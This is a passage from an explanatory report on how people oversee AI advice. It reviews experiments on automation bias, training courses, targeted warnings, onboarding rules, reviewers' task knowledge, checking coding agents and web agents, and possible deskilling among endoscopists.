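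Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible when it fits the user's earlier experience with the tool. They found that the machine-learning methods they tested in three high-stakes domains did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing new errors when training the new version, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. These results concern methods from 2019 and don't show how often updates to today's language models mislead experienced users. But the reasoning applies to any tool that starts making errors in different places, provided that its users have learned where the old errors were and check less elsewhere.

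The clerk stopped checking printed invoices because in her experience she didn't need to, so she will learn about the new errors only if a supplier complains or someone audits the accounts. A new employee who trusted nothing and checked all 1,000 invoices equally well would let through 6 errors, one-seventh as many as the experienced clerk, but would have to do far more work. An update can also make experience outdated in a harmless way. If the new version read handwriting perfectly and made no new errors, the clerk would keep checking handwritten invoices unnecessarily.

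A questionnaire about how long or how often someone has used the tool would not reveal either kind of outdated experience. The clerk would report years of daily use and could describe the tool's weaknesses in detail, but she would be describing a version that no longer exists. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer who uses it five times a day notices half of its errors, she needs about six months to be reasonably sure of noticing three. If the vendor changes the model more often than that, she may never learn where one version fails before the next replaces it. She would then depend on the vendor, or on colleagues who test each new version, to tell her where the current version fails.

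## What training courses and tool introductions achieve

Someone who has tested an AI tool can tell a new reviewer in ten minutes what she might otherwise need six months of daily use to learn. A course on AI may not cover this, because courses teach different things. Some explain how AI works in general, some explain how to operate one tool, and some explain where that tool tends to fail. Others let people practise accepting and rejecting the tool's advice and then tell them which decisions were right.

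| What people learn | Example | Steps it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works in general | Language models can invent references | Suspecting an answer |
| How to operate the tool | Which button opens the source of a claim | Checking; changing the decision |
| Where this tool fails | It misreads totals on handwritten invoices | Suspecting the right answers; finding the mistake |
| Practice with feedback | Judge 50 answers, then see which were wrong | All four |

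General knowledge of how AI works is useful with any tool, but the reviewer still has to work out which answers to check. If the tool has functions for checking its advice, operating instructions help her use them. They also make the tool easier to use, which may lead her to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Learning where the tool fails helps her decide which answers to check. Practice with feedback shows her the good advice she rejected, which ordinary work seldom does.

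### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The course had to include hands-on practice in prompting and in evaluating content, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

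The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

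These averages understate the effect of each planted error, because half of the flawed group's cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, physicians in the flawed group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger still among those who read the wrong advice.

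All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or they might have done far worse, which would mean the 20 hours of training were useful. The trial does show that physicians can finish a course of this length, with a part on critical evaluation, and still follow wrong advice often enough to lose a good deal of accuracy.

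To measure what the training does, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and then see whether flawed advice lowers the trained half's performance less. If they ran the same experiment with a second group of 44 physicians who had no training, then, judging from the published margin of error, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the drop differed by at least 11 or 12 points between the groups, for example 14 points without training and 2 or 3 with it. Few courses are likely to have so large an effect, so the trial would need more physicians than that.

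An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. It compared trained physicians who could use a language model with trained physicians who had only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, the group with the model scored 71.4% and the group without it scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that AI education is critical, but both groups had that education, so the result shows that the model helped trained physicians, not whether the training itself made a difference.

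The language model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Part of that gap may come from the grading, which rewarded thorough answers written under time pressure. But these trained physicians probably also left good advice unused. If so, a course that taught them only caution would lead them to leave even more of it unused.

### Consultants who learned to write prompts

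The best-known experiment on operating instructions found that they made things worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave tasks to Boston Consulting Group consultants, who had either no AI, GPT alone, or GPT with an overview of how to write prompts for it. The researchers chose one task because it was beyond what the AI could do. In this task, the consultants read interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo recommending and justifying a course of action.

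MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which human graders judged whether consultants' recommendations were correct. Consultants with GPT did 13 percentage points worse than those without AI, and consultants who also had the prompting overview did 24 points worse. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

That explains why the AI did harm, but not why the overview nearly doubled it. Perhaps people who have just learned to write prompts use the AI for more of the task, or get more polished answers from it and find them more convincing. They may also feel that they now know the tool. None of this would make them better at telling when the AI is wrong, since the overview covered how to get answers from it.

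The result comes from a task on which the AI was likely to mislead people. The overview may have made the consultants more willing to accept the AI's output without making them better at telling good output from bad. If so, the same overview could help on a task that the AI does well, and an employer would gain or lose from prompt training depending on how much of the work the AI can do well. The 2023 model is long out of date, and a current one may easily do a task that it failed, but the problem will recur wherever staff can't tell which tasks are still too hard for the AI.

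### Knowing how a writing assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on whether people oversee a tool better if they also understand how it works. Studies in aviation and other safety-critical fields had found that operators who understand a system more fully are better at stepping in when it fails, and the researchers expected the same for AI writing assistants.

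The researchers chose 48 people who said they knew little about such assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produces its suggestions, such as how a large language model continues the text and the platform filters the results before showing them.

All participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, offered up to five ways to continue. Two of every five suggestions contained a planted grammar or spelling error. The researchers chose these errors because they are easy to recognize and fix.

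People who had watched the longer video did better on a short quiz about how the assistant worked. But their finished letters contained moderately more language errors per word (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations), and they had accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word written. The two groups' letters received similar ratings for relevance, flow and tone.

This result is less solid than it sounds, mainly because native English speakers were unevenly split between the groups. They made up 16 of the 24 people who watched the short video but only 10 of the 24 who watched the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they do not describe the same check for errors in the finished letters, where native speakers would have the clearest advantage. They also used a one-sided test although the difference went against their prediction,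 but the result is still statistically significant with a two-sided test (p-value of about 0.025).

The other finding, on accepted suggestions, came from an exploratory analysis. The number of faulty suggestions accepted per word rises when someone accepts more suggestions of every kind, so the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty is a better measure of how well people tell faulty suggestions from good ones. The groups did not differ significantly on that share (p = 0.084). In a pilot with eight people, it was 22% after the short video and 11% after the long one, which is the opposite pattern. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 40%, so both pilot groups were avoiding errors to some extent.

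Still, the experiment does not support the idea that explaining how a system works helps people catch its mistakes. In interviews, most of the letter writers in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. Some had avoided those suggestions, while others had accepted and then corrected them. Rismani and colleagues think the longer explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so encouraged too much trust. The video may have contributed by telling people that the platform filters the suggestions, which sounds like quality control, although the filter only removed duplicates and blocked content.

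The topics listed for the video did not include the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes. For beginners, the result is compatible with the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. In this study, the researchers assigned the extra knowledge at random.

### Warnings about particular kinds of case

A targeted warning can help a reviewer even if it doesn't make her better at spotting mistakes. The invented reviewer who judged 80 right and 20 wrong answers made 82 good decisions before any warning. A general warning made her warier of every answer and lowered this to about 79.5. Suppose the warning instead names one type of question, which accounts for 30 of the 100 answers but 15 of the 20 errors. She becomes as wary as the general warning made her, but only of those 30 answers.

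She now catches 9 errors and accepts about 75 right answers, which makes about 84 good decisions. Her d' over all 100 answers rises from 1.12 to about 1.39, because the warning already separates some of the errors from the right answers. This works only if the errors are concentrated among the 30 answers the warning covers. If those answers had contained only 6 of the errors, their proportional share, she would have made about 81 good decisions, slightly fewer than with no warning.

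Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people. Participants told real hotel reviews from fake ones, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI and some with a mock AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group used the mock AI and also saw a note on the kinds of cases it often got wrong. The note gave the AI's accuracy for that kind of case, such as 20%.

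Each person judged 30 items. On 20 of them, the AI was right 95% of the time. The other ten were of two kinds that the AI got right only 40% and 20% of the time, such as very short reviews or pictures of two similar woodpeckers. The design therefore separates two errors fairly well, because people lose accuracy mainly by rejecting right advice on the 20 ordinary items and mainly by accepting wrong advice on the other ten.

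The notes reduced over-reliance less than one might expect. Across the three tasks, people with the notes did significantly better than people with only the AI on just one of six kinds of difficult case, telling apart two woodpeckers. People did this reasonably well without AI and worse with its suggestions. Adding the notes brought performance back to roughly the level without AI.

Under-reliance may have fallen too. Compared with people without AI, people with the AI alone scored about 14 percentage points higher on the ordinary reviews, and people who also had the notes scored about 21 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who see warnings on some cases rely on the AI more when no warning appears. That would be reasonable, since the lack of a warning is then evidence that the answer is right. However, the paper does not report a significant difference between the two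 gains.

People with the AI and the notes were more accurate overall than people without AI on reviews and birds, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without notes on any task. Blanchard and colleagues summarize the study as showing better error verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, which overstates these results. With about 25 people per group, the study could have missed real benefits, but it did not demonstrate them on all three tasks.

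People could have used the notes to score much higher in the review task. Every review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of reviews of a certain kind, the opposite answer is right for 80% of them. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have judged 26 of the 30 reviews correctly (87%). Accepting every AI answer would have given 22 correct (73%). People with the notes averaged about 70%.

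Cabrera and colleagues think that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew from the notes that it was likely to be wrong. Without AI, people judged only 56% of the reviews correctly, so rereading a review probably did little to help them decide.

Outside the laboratory, people would probably stop using a tool for a known kind of case if it got most of those cases wrong. A more realistic warning might be that the tool gets 15% of handwritten totals wrong. Reversing or rejecting all of those answers would be foolish, so the warning is useful only if the reviewer can check them. If she can, the warning lets her check everything else less closely.

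In these experiments, targeted warnings about the AI's weaknesses made no significant difference to how much people trusted it, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Cabrera and colleagues still advise keeping the warnings few, short and limited to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

### A warning light for each answer

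A warning can also apply to a single answer rather than a kind of case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant planted errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families.

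Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All of them had already had AI training, so the cues added something the training had not supplied. The trial does not show which cue was responsible, but the traffic light seems more likely, because the benchmark figure is the same for every answer, like the "80% correct" message that had little effect in the tissue experiment.

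The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. A researcher had inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, so other language models were not especially likely to make the same errors. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make it too, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A physician who had learned to rely on the light would be more likely to accept that mistake than one who had never used it. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

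### Finding out what to teach

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a five-step procedure that automatically finds where an AI tool fails, so that people can be taught about it. The procedure searches for groups of cases in which people currently rely on the AI too much or too little, which is more useful for a lesson than a list of the AI's errors.

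1. Some people do the task without AI. Others do it with AI, and the researchers record each time whether they used the AI's answer. The AI must not have seen these cases in training, or it will look better than it is.
2. A model converts each case into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together, as on a map.
3. An algorithm looks for a region of this map where a single rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would produce more right decisions than people's present habits. The region must be neither tiny nor huge, and the rule must be the better choice for a large enough share of the cases in it.
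4. A language model describes the region in words. The software then looks for counterexamples, such as cases outside the region that fit the description, and the language model revises it.
5. The algorithm assumes that people will follow the new rule and searches for the next region where there is still something to gain.

People then learn the rules in an introductory lesson before they start work. The third step depends on a quantity that Mozannar and colleagues call the gain. For each case in a region, they take the loss under people's present habits and subtract the loss under the rule:

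gain = sum over all cases of (loss under present habits − loss under the rule)

If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the gain is the number of extra right decisions the rule would produce. The table shows this gain for an invented tool that helps people spot traffic lights, with 100 images of each kind, assuming people use the AI's answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong.

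| Kind of image | People right alone | AI right | People use the AI on | Right now | Right with the best rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, distant lights | 25 | 90 | 40 | 51 | 90 (use the AI) | 39 |
| Brake lights that look like signals | 90 | 20 | 40 | 62 | 90 (ignore the AI) | 28 |
| Lights in fog | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 (use the AI) | 0 |

A lesson based on the AI's errors would cover only the brake lights. But people get even more decisions wrong on small, distant lights, where they reject advice that is usually right. The AI is much better than people in fog, but they need no lesson on this because they already use its advice there.

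In the real traffic-light task, which used noisy images from a driver's perspective, the introduction raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with having none. This is among the better evidence that teaching can improve final decisions. The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge. One possible reason is that the AI's mistakes on these questions did not fall into groups that a person could recognize as easily as a distant traffic light.

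Mozannar and colleagues also tried skipping the lesson and showing only the recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each question. That made people less accurate. The result is hard to reconcile with the benefit of the physicians' traffic light, which also appeared beside each answer. The two displays gave different information, and the researchers produced them in different ways. The value of either depends on how often it is right about a new case.

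The procedure replaced an earlier one in which people saw examples from each region and described the pattern themselves. The AI in that study was synthetic, so the researchers knew the true patterns, and only half of the participants described them accurately. Those who did went on to perform significantly better, but understanding the pattern may not have caused the improvement, since people who are quick to see patterns may be better at the task anyway. Because many people draw the wrong lesson from examples alone, Mozannar and colleagues now supply the description.

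If software can work out whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right, it could send each case to the better of the two without teaching anyone. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that such systems exist and would suit someone who only wanted the most accurate sorting of cases. They chose simple regions with descriptions because they wanted a person to make every decision and understand the rule she was following. Teaching is therefore most useful where a person has to make the final decision anyway, or where she knows things about a case that the software doesn't.

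### Practice, time and new versions

Even people who have the right information in front of them may need practice to use it. Cabrera and colleagues found that people with the notes became more accurate over the 30 items, by about 0.6 percentage points per item on reviews and 0.3 on birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over the session. On reviews, they started out no better than people who had the AI without notes. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that testing only the first few decisions after a lesson could miss much of its benefit.

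The strongest evidence that practice helps still comes from the life-support simulations, in which people who had experienced a failure followed fewer wrong diagnoses than people who had only been warned. Teachers have started to build similar exercises for chatbots. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. Giving some students only the lecture would show how much the exercise adds.

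How long these effects last is mostly guesswork. Cabrera and colleagues' task took about 15 minutes and showed the notes whenever they applied, so participants didn't have to remember them. Rismani and colleagues' participants wrote their letters soon after watching the video. Neither experiment tested people again weeks later or with a different tool. The effect of a lesson could fade before a reviewer meets her first serious error, especially if the tool is rarely wrong.

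Lessons about one tool's weak spots can't be expected to carry over to another tool, or a new version of the same tool, that fails on different cases. Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers issue updated descriptions with each new version. In the invoice example, the clerk had no way of noticing that the new version misreads foreign currencies, but the developers could have told her in such a description. Developers are well placed to write it because they can run the new version on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it.

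After an update, the automatic procedure needs more than that, because someone has to watch people work with the new version to find the regions where they now rely on it too much or too little. The decisions people made without AI remain valid, and the new version can process the same cases overnight. But the record of when people used the AI's answer reflects their habits with the old version, including whatever the last lesson taught them.

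## Why reviewers also need to know the task

Suppose the vendor tells the invoice clerk that the new version of her tool misreads foreign currencies. She now knows which invoices to check. But if one of them is in Japanese and she can't tell the total from the tax, she can doubt the tool's figure but not correct it. She can accept the figure anyway, send the invoice back, or pay someone who reads Japanese.

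Whether that is worth the trouble depends on more than how suspicious she is. Roughly, a check pays if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the check would find and fix the error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Warnings and familiarity with the tool change a reviewer's estimate of p. Task knowledge mostly raises q and lowers c.

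In a hypothetical example, an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $200. An expert can check it in five minutes, worth $5, and would catch 90% of errors, so her check prevents $18 of losses on average. A beginner needs 40 minutes, worth $20, and would catch 30% of errors, so her check prevents only $6. Both are equally suspicious of the answer, but only the expert's check is worth the time. The beginner's check would be worthwhile only if the answer had more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Even that threshold is too low, because a beginner may also "correct" an answer that was right.

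### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review the work of an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits code itself. The 36 participants knew at least the basics of the programming language Python, and each used the agent to write six short functions. For each task, the code had to pass automatic tests before participants could submit it.

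The agent's code was correct for two of the tasks. For another two, it failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. For the last two, the code had silent defects, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Those who rated their Python skill higher fixed more.

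| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

People who often handed multistep tasks to agentic AI tools fixed no more defects than people who rarely did. Their experience was with such tools in general, since the researchers had built the interface for the study.

The sample is small for conclusions about skill. Each person met only two silent defects, so beginners fixed about 2 out of 12 and advanced programmers 8 out of 14. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, with a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.60, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to strong. The result for agentic tools is no more precise and is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.4. The study is therefore better evidence that Python skill matters than that experience with agents doesn't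 matter. The defects also varied a lot in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest.

The logs of what participants did are more informative. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example supplied with the task nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero, but to think of that test, she had to realize that the code might mishandle refunds.

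Participants did not test specifically for most of the 43 defects that remained. They missed six after relying on the required tests alone, 23 after general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code, and five after testing for a different problem. For another five, they produced output that showed the defect but did not see what it meant. They recognized the last four but did not manage to fix them.

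Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so a reminder to check would have added little. They needed to know what to check. One participant, who had understood "the expected output but not all of the implementation", accepted the code after running the tests.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of them did not knowingly give up because checking was too much work. Someone who doesn't know the task well may overestimate how much her check could have found, and so stop too early. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

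Participants also got better at the task during the session. After the first three functions, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognized more of the defects. Everybody got this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice alone.

A visible failure had a less lasting effect, if it had any. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. This would fit with complacency returning quickly, although the second figure comes from just six people.

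### Experienced doctors and wrong advice

Medical studies can compare people whose task knowledge differs by years of training. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions harmed very experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers did hardly better than inexperienced ones on these cases, getting 24.8% right compared with 19.8%.

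When the tool's suggestion was right, all three groups seem to have graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that watched its radiologists only when the tool was right would see almost no difference in accuracy between them. The groups were small, though, and the readers' answers had no consequences for patients.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample and also measured how participants did without AI advice. In the study, 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same images in a new order, with diagnoses supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up these diagnoses, 18 of them right and three wrong, but did not tell participants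 this.

| Clinical experience | People | Correct on the 3 images with wrong AI advice: alone → with AI | Correct on the 18 images with right AI advice: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% → 17% | 69% → 83% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% → 24% | 64% → 81% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% → 27% | 67% → 83% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% → 36% | 71% → 87% |

The most experienced physicians were the most accurate when given wrong advice, mainly because they were also the most accurate without advice. Hedman and colleagues conclude from an index of automation bias that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group, but its average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. The students lost about half of the accuracy they had without advice, and the most experienced physicians lost about a third. By that measure, experience helped somewhat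 but did not prevent the harm.

The three images were also harder than the rest. Without AI, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. Students got 35% right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so they had hardly any knowledge to check the AI's advice against. A different set of three images might also have produced different results for the experienced physicians.

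The published counts also show that participants did not tell right advice from wrong when it contradicted them. They gave up a right diagnosis 54% of the time when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong one 51% of the time when the AI was right. Some of these changes were probably just inconsistency, since participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. The AI still raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, because it was right on six images out of seven.

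An autism study seems to give the most dramatic result on experience, but it is based on very few decisions. For the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, to decide whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four real case files, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviors and suggested a diagnosis.

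| | Correct when the software was wrong | Correct when the software was right |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 0 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Training completed | 4 of 6 | 9 of 16 |

Leroy and colleagues found a significant interaction between training and whether the software was right (p = 0.031). But the contrast under wrong advice comes from ten decisions, and an exact test on those gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the two cases with wrong advice also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Only four of the ten decisions concerned the other case, and only two of those were by trainees. The result is consistent with the mammogram experiment but is weak additional evidence.

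Professional experience may help even less when the AI fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They found many of these cancers without AI, so a lack of task knowledge doesn't explain the drop. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening.

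In another experiment described in the review, physicians received the same wrong diagnostic advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. If that is typical, part of the problem is how doctors take advice in general, and a better understanding of AI would not fix that part.

### What effort can make up for

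A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can try to look it up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well this works. They paid 106 freelancers to each review GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After reading each of its answers, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, which came to about 16 hours per person over the whole study.

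Participants answered 73 to 74% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 alone answered 75% correctly, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer unread. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it did not improve their accuracy. On average, research made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

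The model dates from 2023, and today's models would answer more of these questions correctly. But reviewers would still have the same difficulty, because someone with no legal training can find a relevant rule online and not know whether an exception applies. In the formula, these reviewers had a high c and a low q.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suspect that people succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because they asked more about the questions they found hardest, but the result is not evidence that questioning the model further made up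 for missing knowledge.

This suggests that task knowledge is also of limited use, because it helps a reviewer catch an error only when she knows something that the AI gets wrong. Such cases will become rarer as models improve. A physician who knows less than the model about a rare disease is in much the same position as the freelancers.

Other reviewers know enough but don't make the effort. Cognitive forcing is meant to help them by making them commit to an answer, or pause, before they see the advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite *To trust or to think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Reviewers who answer first may notice a disagreement with the AI that they would otherwise have missed.

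Committing to an answer is not enough by itself, though. The participants in the ear-infection study diagnosed every image before they saw the AI's advice, and they still gave up more than half of their right answers when the advice was wrong. They had given those answers in an earlier round and may have forgotten them. The study also can't show whether committing helped a little, because nobody saw the advice first.

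In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants each answered four hard questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for each of the two possible answers. In an exploratory analysis, this half did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong. Over all questions, they got 73% right and the others got 69%, which was not a significant difference.

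Forcing people to think also takes time on every answer. If an AI tool is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 pauses delay a right answer. That may be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis but not for a hundred routine emails. Pausing also does little to help someone who would not recognize the mistake however long she looked.

### Making an agent's work easier to check

Developers can also make checking easier. AI agents often produce a trace, a record of their steps, which may include dozens of actions and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it.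 Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that lists the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. An icon shows whether the agent met each requirement, failed to meet it, or found too little information. Twelve other employees judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They used this display for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four.

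| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, but not find more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught exactly 13 of the 24 errors with either display. Accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48 because participants rejected fewer right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it. All of this is uncertain with twelve participants, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

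The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the trace wrongly listed it as met. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit the display would have in everyday use.

In an earlier comparison of three designs, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. People can easily recognize a reasonable plan without knowing much about the subject, but they need more knowledge, or another search, to see that the agent used the wrong price.

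*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI advice helps doctors most when they can check it easily. Software that marks a spot on an image shows the doctor exactly where to look, but a written diagnosis has to be judged as a whole, which takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The difficulty of checking written advice may explain why the physicians gained so little, but the trial did not test this.

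### Whether using AI wears skill away

If reviewers need to know the task, an AI tool could make their reviews less reliable by giving them less reason to practise it. The main evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

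*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and remained lower after adjustment for other factors.

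The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but it may not reflect lost skill. The study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so a seasonal change or some other trend could have caused it. Once a center has the software, staff may also use it more for some kinds of patients than others, and the patients examined without it may have fewer adenomas. Adjustment removes such differences only to the extent that the records capture them. Only 19 doctors performed the 1,443 procedures, yet the published interval is close to what one gets by treating every procedure as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

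Even if AI use caused the drop, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully rather than the skill itself. A doctor used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully without it, and might recover quickly once she notices. Three months of data can't show whether the change lasts.

Doctors' detection rate rose with the software on, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomized trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. These gains are larger than the Polish drop. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that more recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on the benefit, and that there is little evidence on whether using the software improves or weakens endoscopists' own performance over time.

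Trainees may even learn from AI tools. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who trained with AI to those who trained conventionally, and concluded that AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The idea is still plausible, because a beginner who sees the software mark a growth she overlooked gets immediate feedback. An expert who would have found the growth anyway may only learn to wait for the marker.

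Outside medicine, the evidence here is mostly self-reported. For example, one of the twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". That may well be true, but it is the user's own impression rather than a measurement.

The colonoscopy figures do not directly measure oversight, because Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found adenomas with the software off. A doctor reviewing AI advice has the software on and needs to notice growths it failed to mark. The British screening readers had a similar task and missed more cancers with AI than without it, but the study did not follow them over months of use to see whether the problem grew.

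## What the law asks of reviewers, and how to test whether they are ready

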